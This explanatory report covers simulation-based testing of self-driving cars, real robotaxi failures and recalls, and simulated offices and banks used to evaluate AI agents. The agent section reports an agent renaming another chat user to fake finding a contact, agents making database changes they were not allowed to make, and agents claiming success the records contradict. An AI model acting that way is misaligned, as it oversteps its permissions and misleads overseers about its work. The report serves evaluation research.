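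Fewer collisions don't always make simulated traffic more realistic. Montali and colleagues point out that real traffic includes distracted drivers and that a badly driven car should sometimes crash. Some entries in their 2023 challenge discarded simulated futures that contained collisions. This could remove crashes that were the tested car's fault and make it look safer than it is.

Engineers may also want to choose how cautious the other drivers are. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a model with separate controls for safety, road-keeping, speed and acceleration. An early version met its speed target mostly by stalling 76% of the road users it steered. The final version fixed this but scored well below the best models without such controls on realism.

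### How quickly a person would have reacted

Models of human reaction time provide benchmarks, such as the attentive driver in Waymo's collision avoidance tests. The software fails if it crashes in a conflict where the model driver avoids a crash.

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes two driver models based on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The simpler one brakes at 6 m/s², starting 0.35 seconds after the time to collision falls below a threshold. The other, called the careful and competent human driver, lifts off the accelerator, then increases its braking to 7.59 m/s² at a rate of 12.65 m/s³. This increase takes about 0.6 seconds, which at 10 metres per second adds nearly 3 metres to the stopping distance.

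Waymo calls its model of an attentive driver NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict). The model responds faster to a hazard that becomes apparent suddenly than to one that develops slowly. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), it can steer out of the way as well as brake.

Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by shortening the response time, which is similar to choosing a quicker human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* explains that the company uses a faster benchmark driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. In the two-car example, a difference of 0.2 seconds is enough to change the result, because the benchmark driver can avoid the crash by reacting in 1.1 seconds but not in 1.3 seconds.

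These models need experiments with people, and people vary more than the models do. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents a model that reacts as evidence of a coming collision builds up. Like the human participants, it reacted faster in the more urgent of two scenarios, but its reaction times varied less than theirs. In the urgent scenario, about 10% of the participants crashed without any noticeable reaction, possibly because they were distracted. Simulated traffic should include people like this, even though a benchmark for good driving should leave them out.

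### Scoring realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the main public comparison of simulated road users. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and a map, and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. Positions update ten times a second, so each simulated future, or rollout, has 80 steps. A scene can contain up to 128 road users. Entrants simulate only each road user's position and heading, not camera or lidar data.

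The 2023 version compared the rollouts with the real eight seconds on nine measures:

- movement: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- interaction: distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision
- map: distance to the road edge and leaving the road

The 2025 version added a measure for running red lights. For each measure, the scorer makes a histogram of the simulated values and looks up the probability of the real value. If a fifth of a car's simulated speeds fall in the same range as its real speed at some moment, that moment scores 0.2. The scorer takes the geometric mean over time, so moments that score 0.2 and 0.05 average to 0.1. The combined score is a weighted average of all the measures. In the 2023 version, collisions and leaving the road counted double.

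Submitting 32 different futures usually scores better than submitting the most likely one 32 times, because the real driver may have done something less likely. Even an exact copy of the real future scores below 1, because the score doesn't depend on the order of events. If a car slowed down, for example, its real speeds are spread over several ranges.

Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, report a combined score of 0.7867, the highest among the recent published results here. Lu and colleagues list scores for an exact copy of the recording and for a crude model in which everyone keeps the same speed and direction:

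| | Movement | Interaction | Map | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 0.399 |
| *RLFTSim* | 0.493 | 0.813 | 0.921 | 0.787 |
| Copy of the recording | 0.557 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.833 |

The best model's score is now about 89% of the way from the crude model's score to the copy's, up from 82% for the best entry in the original 2023 paper. The comparison is approximate because the scoring has changed, and the figures for the copy come from a 2024 paper.

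The top scores are now improving very slowly. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reported 0.7858, and the difference from 0.7867 is only about three times the standard error that Ahmadi and colleagues give for similar scores. They warn that scores may be levelling off because of weaknesses in the metric. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026, though the leaderboards remain open.

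### Normal traffic and unusual actions

A high score means the simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic overall. The score doesn't measure how the car behind would respond if the tested car did something no driver did in the recording. In the challenge, the entrant's model also controls the car that stands in for the tested one, and it scores higher for staying close to the recording.

Rare mistakes also barely change an average. If a simulator matches the copy of the recording in 999 of 1,000 scenes and scores zero in the other, its combined score falls by about 0.0008, slightly less than the difference between the two recent results above. But if the failed scene is the one where the tested car brakes hard, the simulator is useless for testing the case that matters.

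Zhang and colleagues took control of the tested car away from the simulator and made the car depart from the recording. They counted how often the other road users hit it or each other, left the road, drove the wrong way or moved in physically impossible ways. Models with better realism scores did not always react better.

Passing this test doesn't show that the reactions are human. A simulated driver that always brakes in time, as an IDM driver might, would do very well, but there is no recording of what the real driver would have done. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that a model can predict what follows an action without correctly identifying how the world would respond to an action nobody chose.

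Newer models that generate driving video have the same problem. When *ReactDrive* (2026) gave the tested car a different path, it had no real video of the outcome for comparison, so it relied on estimated collisions, how closely the car followed the new path, and which videos people thought looked better. A more direct check would be to have a test car brake unexpectedly on a track and measure how human drivers behind it respond. This would provide real reactions, but only for a few situations, because each one costs money to stage.

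### Does the traffic model change the ranking?

Several studies suggest that changing the traffic model can change which of two software versions performs better in simulation. A developer comparing two versions may not need perfectly realistic traffic if the better one wins under any reasonable traffic model.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested planners against eight kinds of traffic in 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. PDM is a rule-based planner that won a nuPlan competition in 2023. PPO learned to drive by self-play, meaning practice in traffic made up of copies of itself. The hybrid uses PDM until it can't find an acceptable path, then switches to PPO. Five of the eight kinds of traffic gave these scores out of 100:

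| Traffic | PDM | PPO | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 56.9 | 53.4 | 65.1 |
| IDM | 63.9 | 58.1 | 69.1 |
| SMART | 61.1 | 56.8 | 68.2 |
| Aggressive self-play drivers | 55.4 | 58.0 | 63.3 |
| Cautious self-play drivers | 47.7 | 52.3 | 55.5 |

The hybrid ranked first with every model, so any of them would have identified the best planner, but PDM and PPO changed order between models. PPO may have had an advantage in the last two rows because it learned by self-play, as the simulated drivers in those rows did, although those drivers had different goals.

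PPO had also adapted too closely to traffic made up of other PPO drivers. In a separate set of 1,000 difficult scenes, it almost never caused a collision in such traffic, but its collision rate was about ten times higher in IDM traffic. More training did not steadily reduce the difference.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) reports another reversal, after replacing IDM traffic with a learned model. In IDM traffic, the recorded human driving scored 75.9, below the 83.2 of Diffusion-Planner, a learned planner. In the learned traffic, the human driving scored 94.3 and the planner 88.5. The human path was a replay and couldn't adapt when IDM vehicles moved differently from the recorded ones, which probably explains much of its low score in IDM traffic.

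The scoring rules can change rankings as well. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that some measures reward staying close to the recorded path, which penalises planners that drive well but differently. It also cites a 2025 study by Hagedorn and colleagues in which planners looked better in IDM traffic than in learned traffic. The size of the difference varied between planners, and their ranking changed.

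When two versions of a driving system score closely, a sensible developer would therefore repeat the comparison with several traffic models. If the ranking changes, the developer needs to find out which traffic model is most realistic in the scenes that caused the change, or treat the two versions as tied.

### Data and computing

Learned traffic models can be trained with little computing. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) used four consumer graphics cards for both training and fine-tuning, and Distelzweig and colleagues used a version of SMART with a million parameters. Scoring can be a bigger problem. The challenge's test set has 44,920 scenes, and simulating each one 32 times produces about 1.4 million rollouts. *UniMM* (2025) used a subset of the validation data for exploratory experiments because calculating the metrics on the full set took too long.

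The recordings are much harder to obtain. Waymo's dataset comes from about 103,000 clips of 20 seconds, or 574 hours of selected driving, and nuPlan has 1,282 hours from four cities. People had to drive the cars to collect the data, and perception software had to turn the sensor readings into tracks of every nearby road user. Researchers can use these datasets without paying for that work, but a company entering a new city may need its own recordings of how people drive there.

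Self-play replaces most of this data with computation. PufferDrive, a simulator that produces no camera or lidar images, runs about 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan. It leaves out traffic lights and stop signs, and its pedestrians and cyclists follow recorded paths. GigaFlow, another self-play system, covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training, nearly four times Waymo's driverless total on real roads.

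Simulating long distances doesn't make simulated drivers behave like people, however. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a realism score of 0.68 for self-play alone and 0.725 after adding a little human data. SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving, scored 0.755 but crashed more often. The safer self-play drivers may be good enough for training a planner, but estimating crash rates requires simulated drivers that make human mistakes at human rates.

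### Police, road workers, school buses and emergency crews

Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists cars, pedestrians and cyclists as the three kinds of simulated road user. Each is a box with a position and a heading. A police officer directing traffic is therefore simulated as a pedestrian standing in a junction, without hand signals, and a road worker holding a stop sign is simulated as a pedestrian without the sign. School buses have no flashing lights or stop arms, and fire engines have no sirens. The simulation also leaves out road users who enter after it starts, so the girl in Santa Monica would never have appeared if she had been undetected behind the Suburban at the start.

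These omissions also make everyone else's behaviour misleading. If an officer waves drivers through a red light, the recording shows several cars breaking the law for no apparent reason. A model trained on it could learn to run ordinary red lights, or learn to ignore these cases as noise and stop when an officer is waving it through. Drivers who stop for a school bus or pull over for an ambulance seem to be reacting to an ordinary large vehicle.

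Collecting more data of the same kind would help only slowly. If an officer directed traffic in one scene in 10,000, Waymo's 487,000 training scenes would contain about 49 examples. Because many scenes overlap, these might come from only about ten separate occasions. That is too few to learn how officers in different cities signal or how drivers respond when a signal is unclear.

A company with a large fleet can search its own recordings for flashing lights, stop arms and people in high-visibility clothing, then pay staff to label what each person was signalling. Waymo, which has recalled software over its cars' behaviour around school buses, drives enough miles to collect such encounters every week. A company with a few test cars would have to hire people to act out these encounters on a track.

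## Where validation failed on the road

After a self-driving car fails in public, investigators and regulators usually publish what the car did and what the company changed, but rarely what the company had simulated beforehand. A reader can often tell whether engineers had designed the software for a situation, but not whether they had tested it well.

The best-documented failures have four kinds of cause, and most cases involve more than one. Sometimes nobody had listed the situation the vehicle met. Sometimes engineers had listed it, but the software handled it wrongly. Sometimes a fix passed the company's own tests, but the failures continued on the road. And sometimes the company misread or withheld evidence.

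### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The system classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

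The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm and relied on the operator to take over, but the operator was looking at a phone. Braking at 6 m/s² for those 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 23 mph.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its self-driving system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, varying how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

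The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. It relied on the remaining operator to catch the software's mistakes but did little to check that operators were watching the road.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's braking switched on and had the software keep an object's path when its classification changed. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new software, which identified a pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The replay is good evidence that Uber fixed this fault, but much weaker evidence that the software would handle other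 pedestrians in unexpected places.

### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

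According to Cruise's recall report of November 2023, the software mistook the impact for a side collision. It was programmed to clear the lane after such a collision, which is reasonable when the collision is minor. The engineering firm Exponent, which reviewed the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software did not keep track of them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would have checked before driving on.

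Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ruling out even the higher rate would take 30 million miles without such a collision, by the exposure formula, and Cruise's driverless cars had covered only about 5 million. A simulator could have run a scenario with a person under the car thousands of times, but only if somebody had thought to include it. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one.

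Cruise's handling of the evidence did further damage. In a review for the company published in January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the day after the crash. Staff played regulators a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The firm blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

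The state suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service three weeks after the crash. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* gave no end date for the suspension. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The software fault was fairly simple to fix, but a regulator that relies on a company's own account of its tests also has to be able to trust the company.

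### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars could do this, but a software release in August 2025 made some of them drive off too soon. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator NHTSA, the software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

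NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a report that a Waymo had passed a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September, the first known incident. According to NHTSA, the car drove past the bus's front crossing arm, close to children who were getting off, and then past the stop arm on the other side. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week.

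Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". The recall report does not describe that validation. Waymo reported 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Its safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on a recall, which Waymo filed on 10 December.

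But the incidents continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the Austin school district listing 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. The cars in some of those five incidents may not have had the fix yet, since the rollout took until 17 November, but that can't explain the later incidents. By late January the district had documented 23, and its spokesperson said violations had continued after the recall, according to Education Week.

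The August release may not have been the only cause. Waymo linked 12 citations nationwide to the fault, fewer than the 19 incidents in Austin alone. This is only weak evidence, because incidents and citations aren't quite the same thing.

In November 2025, a NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it would stop driving in Austin at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the school district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district was still asking for this in January. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company would keep analysing its cars' performance and making fixes (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). The company also pointed to its low rate of crashes with pedestrians (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*).

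On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether Waymo's recall fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that occurred after it. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The public summary does not give the number of incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing.

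Waymo drove far more miles after the fix than before it, so the fix may still have helped even though a majority of the incidents came afterward. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles at the rate NHTSA gave. Between the fix and the opening of the query, Waymo drove roughly 180 million miles, of which perhaps 145 million were in school terms, about eight times as many as during the faulty release. If all the earlier incidents came from that release, a majority after the fix shows only that the rate per mile fell by less than seven-eighths. If NHTSA's count stops in March, the ratio is closer to three, and the rate fell by less than about two-thirds.

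So the fix may have helped a lot without being good enough. Waymo could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars meet and how many they pass, before and after each release.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes in noticeable numbers in spring 2026. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), written by Waymo, states that the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them.

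On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo gave two explanations: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. It's unclear how many of the cars each explanation applies to. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge".

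Waymo restricted freeway driving again and filed a recall in June. It changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June. A Waymo representative quoted in eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* stressed that the company had restricted the cars voluntarily and told regulators before filing.

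The changes did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. AiSeek's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026) dates a further update, meant to reduce these incidents, to 6 November. If that date is right, the 9 November incidents happened three days after the update, though some cars may not have received it by then.

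The three cars on 9 November entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo tried to pass a California Highway Patrol car running a traffic break, in which an officer weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the ban would last until Waymo showed it had corrected the problem.

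Waymo then stopped all freeway driving in the United States. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company filed a second closed-lane recall in November. According to the Machine Record, an online register of incidents, Waymo says that the recall is a standard part of its approach to safety, that nobody was hurt, and that a permanent fix is still in development.

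The 24 entries into closed lanes listed in these filings were not all independent failures. Five happened on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on one day near Burlingame. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat the mistake at the same closure until somebody intervenes. An evaluator should therefore count different closures as well as cars, because a thousand runs with one layout of cones test only that layout.

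It is also hard to tell how much the June changes helped. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can compare failure rates before and after the changes. The filings do show that passing the company's checks in June was not enough to predict good behaviour in October.

### Police hand signals

Waymo filed its other November recall because a car that had stopped for an officer's hand signal might start moving again. Jiemian's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report of NHTSA's notice, reports that the car could then enter the junction without permission and cause a crash. The recall covers software from before an update on 17 September 2026.

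Rivers confirms that Waymo had already fixed this fault when it filed. The filing therefore came about two months after the update, and the school bus recall also came after its fix. When a company owns all its cars and can update them remotely, a recall is often a public record of a repair it has already made.

News coverage of the hand-signal recall gives no count of incidents, so it's hard to judge how common the fault was. It's also unclear from the coverage whether Waymo tested hand signals in simulation, on a track or only on public roads. The EU's approval tests cover stop orders from an officer, but they are a spot check and could easily miss a fault that appears only after the car has stopped.

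### How many vehicles the filings cover

News reports give several different numbers of vehicles for these cases, mostly because each filing covers a different version of the fleet:

| Filing | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| School bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 |
| Freeway construction recall, June 2026 | 3,871 |
| School bus recall query, November 2026 | 2,895 |
| Closed-lane recall, November 2026 | 4,488 |
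| Hand-signal recall, November 2026 | 4,488 |

The June filing gives the number of recalled cars as 3,871, but one press report listed by The Machine Record uses that number for the November recalls. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving. The November recalls cover the fifth and sixth generations, according to Rivers.

The figure of 2,895 comes from Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It is lower than the 3,067 in the original recall, possibly because Waymo has retired some of the older cars. These numbers count the cars running the affected software, which is usually the whole fleet when the software is shared, and don't show how many cars malfunctioned.

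### Sorting the failures by cause

| Case | Fault in the car | Fault in the company's response or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Situation not in the design: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Weak risk assessment and supervision of operators |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Situation apparently not listed: a person trapped after a collision | Failed to tell regulators about the dragging |
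| Waymo, school buses | Listed situation handled wrongly after a software change | Fix passed validation, but incidents continued |
| Waymo, closed lanes | Listed situation missed or given too low a priority | Changes in June did not prevent further entries |
| Waymo, hand signals | Listed situation handled wrongly: the car did not stay stopped | None known |

The sorting is partly guesswork. Waymo's software had a response to school buses, so its engineers had clearly thought about them, but that doesn't prove they had simulated a bus with its stop arm out for long enough to expose the fault. The traffic break is even harder to place because Waymo has not said whether it had prepared for one.

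More realistic simulation would help most with situations that developers have already thought to test but the software handles wrongly. It would have done little to prevent Herzberg's death if nobody at Uber had thought to simulate a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. To find the situations they have missed, developers need suggestions from people with different experience, and real driving to reveal the ones nobody suggested.

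When a fix passes its tests but fails on the road, that is a sign the tests were too similar to the incidents that prompted the fix. Engineers start by recreating those incidents, then adjust the software until it passes. A separate team could build new examples of the same problem, with different cones, road layouts and buses, and hide them from the engineers until the fix is ready. The company could then find out before release whether the fix works only on the recreated incidents.

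None of this would have helped with Cruise's dealings with regulators. Outside access to the original recordings would have.

### Do failures cluster around human authority?

Waymo's recent failures seem to involve situations where someone temporarily overrides the usual rules, such as a school bus driver putting out a stop arm, a road crew closing a lane or an officer holding up a hand. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules, and that the social side was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis.

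Waymo's recalls give this idea some support. The three in 2024 and early 2025 involved physical objects. In February 2024 Waymo recalled 444 vehicles because the software could "inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle", according to ConsumerRecallsUSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash*. It issued another recall that June after a collision with a utility pole. The third, described in NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*, covered 1,212 vehicles in May 2025.

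Of the five known recalls since December 2025, four involve school buses, closed lanes or hand signals. The fifth, in May 2026, involved no officer or temporary rule. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, and its temporary remedy was to restrict driving in bad weather and update its maps.

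Eight recalls are too few to establish a trend. If the eight had occurred in random order, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four involving human authority or temporary rules came among the first three. The evidence is weaker than the 7% suggests, because two of the four concern the same problem with closed lanes, and people noticed the pattern before anyone tested it.

Cases outside the recalls don't settle the question either. According to eWeek, Waymo took its cars off the road during a blackout in San Francisco because they could not handle failed traffic signals. That fits the pattern, since drivers have to follow a different rule when signals fail. The Santa Monica collision, in which a child came out from behind another vehicle, fits less well.

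The selection of cases also exaggerates the pattern. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, and the district reports violations to the police. Road crews and highway patrol officers are likely to report a robotaxi that drives into their work area. If the same car cuts off an ordinary driver without a collision, there may be no public record or report for regulators to investigate.

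Waymo has also expanded its freeway driving and its fleet, so its cars encounter more freeway construction zones and school buses. Without knowing how often the cars encounter officers, cones and stop arms, nobody outside Waymo can say that they fail more often in those situations than in others. The reported failures are consistent with Waymo's low overall crash rate, because none of the school bus or closed-lane incidents in the recall filings led to a collision.

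Several of these cases better support a narrower pattern, in which the car detected the problem and began to respond, but then did the wrong thing. It stopped for the school bus, then drove on because it determined that it was in the way. It stopped for the officer, but then moved off again. On flooded roads it slowed down but kept going, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to situations involving human authority. Some of the cars that entered closed lanes may have detected the cones but prioritised another hazard, while others may not have recognised the closure at all.

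That pattern affects how long a test should run and what it should measure. If a simulated school bus test ends when the car stops, a car that would have driven off too early still passes. If the test continues but counts only collisions, the car can drive past the bus illegally and still pass, as long as no simulated child steps out. A better test would keep the stop arm out for a minute or more, put traffic behind the car, and fail the car if it moves before the arm goes in.

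## Building a simulated institution for a general agent

Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, compare testing a language model to testing an engine, and testing an agent to testing the whole car under various driving conditions. For an agent that works in an institution, those conditions are mostly people, records and rules. Each main part of a driving simulation has a rough equivalent in a simulated benefits office:

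| Driving simulation | Simulated benefits office |
|---|---|
| Camera images and lidar readings | Screens and tool outputs that the agent reads |
| Other road users | Claimants, caseworkers, managers and other agents |
| Brakes, tyres and road surface | Databases, permissions and office software |
| Operational design domain | Job description: the cases the agent may handle and the decisions it may make |

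The comparison with driving helps a tester decide what to leave out of the simulation. An agent that queries databases directly needs no simulated screens, just as a driving planner that receives a list of objects needs no simulated camera. If the agent only handles changes of income for existing claimants, the tester doesn't need to simulate a full fraud investigation. The tester should still include a few cases outside the agent's job, to check that it passes them to a caseworker.

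### Where an office differs from a road

A tester can often copy an office's software exactly, which no developer can do with a road. The records are harder to copy, because real files are confidential and invented ones tend to be tidier. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments, each with its own permissions, and notes that the simulation leaves out informal communication norms and noisy or incomplete records. Some systems also belong to other organisations. The benefits office probably can't copy an outside payroll database, so a tool simulator may have to imitate it.

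Institutional rules are often open to interpretation. Suppose claimants must report a change of income within 30 days unless they have good cause for a delay, and a claimant reports late because her mother was in hospital. Two experienced caseworkers could reasonably disagree about whether that is good cause. The test designer has to pick one answer or accept both, and the agent's score depends on that choice.

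Expected answers can contradict even a short rulebook written by the same people. This happened in τ-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out some of its airline tasks because the expected answers contradicted the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel flights that the policy did not allow it to cancel.

A car crash usually follows the mistake within seconds, but a claimant whom the agent wrongly refuses may not fall behind on her rent until three months later, when the office considers her case closed. A simulator can cover such delays by running time forward. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents manage a simulated lending company for 132 simulated months, through expansions and recessions. But a simulator can only produce consequences its designers built in. The designers would need data on real claimants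 to simulate how many appeal, borrow money or give up after a refusal.

Often there is also no agreed measure of a correct outcome. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 test conversations in τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, and scored them in several ways. A language model that judged the transcripts repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. In 11 conversations the agent made a database change it should not have made. The judge passed at least 10 of these and a stronger judge passed six, while a simple program that compared the expected database changes with the actual ones caught all 11.

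This is a good reason to check what the agent did to the records as well as what it wrote. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes a Microsoft test environment that does this and then checks whether the agent can succeed twenty times in a row.

Correct records don't establish that the agent succeeded either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customer in τ-bench and asked them afterwards whether the agent had succeeded. They said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Some of the people who reported success despite a failed check were probably too generous, since a customer who gets a refund against the rules may well be satisfied. Others may have found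 an acceptable solution that the designers had not listed.

### A company built from real software

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) describes a small fictional software company built from real open-source programs. GitLab holds its code, ownCloud its documents, Plane its task lists and RocketChat its messages. The agent works with a browser, a code editor and a terminal, and testers can reset the programs to their starting state. Some of the data comes from real software projects, and the researchers prepared the rest. A language model plays the agent's colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities.

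Each of the benchmark's 175 tasks is divided into checkpoints worth points. For most checkpoints, a short program inspects the files and websites, for example to see whether the agent has downloaded the right code. A language model grades work that is harder to check automatically, such as a written report. Half of the partial score is the share of points earned, and the agent gets the other half only if it earns every point. An agent that earns four points out of five therefore scores 0.4 out of a possible 1.

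The best agent in the paper, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. That 2025 result is a poor guide to current agents. On WorkBench, another set of simulated office tasks, *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best completion rate rose from 43% in 2024 to 97.7% in 2026. The best agent still caused side effects in about 13 of the 690 tasks (1.9%).

Real software lets an agent do things the designers did not expect. One agent in TheAgentCompany could not find on RocketChat the person it was supposed to ask, so it renamed another user to match. A simulator that offered only the expected actions could not have revealed this behavior.

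The benchmark's scoring was less realistic than its software. Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, an adaptation of the benchmark, found that many of the original scoring programs were faulty. Some rejected correct answers over small formatting differences, and others failed agents for omitting results the task had not asked for.

### A bank with scripted customers

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer with written instructions, such as to return an order. The agent has to follow the company's policy, and it passes if the database ends up in the expected state. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer can also use tools.

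*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends the benchmark with a simulated bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. Fifty-one of the agent's tools appear only in those documents, so the agent must find each one before using it. The designers used language models to generate a structured list of products, fees and rules, then to turn the list into articles. People wrote the 97 tasks with help from language models, and two reviewers who had not worked on the tasks checked each one.

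The customers are partly scripted. In one task, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one was in a jacket pocket. A language model writes whatever the script doesn't cover. Scripting gives every agent the same complication, which makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't show how often real customers would cause it.

At release in March 2026, the best agent completed 25.5% of tasks. Giving agents the necessary documents raised the best result only to 39.7%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has since listed a top score of 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max.

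Shi and colleagues also measured how often an agent completes the same task four times out of four, and the best result was 13.4%. If every task were equally hard, an agent with a 25.5% success rate would do this only 0.4% of the time. The agents must therefore have been fairly reliable on some tasks and failed most of the others, which helps in deciding which cases to give them.

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* adds telephone calls, the closest equivalent here to realistic sensor simulation. With clean audio, three voice agents completed between 31% and 51% of tasks. With accents, street noise, bad connections and interruptions, they completed between 26% and 38%. Agents often failed because they misheard one letter of a name or email address and then could not verify the customer.

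### A generated company

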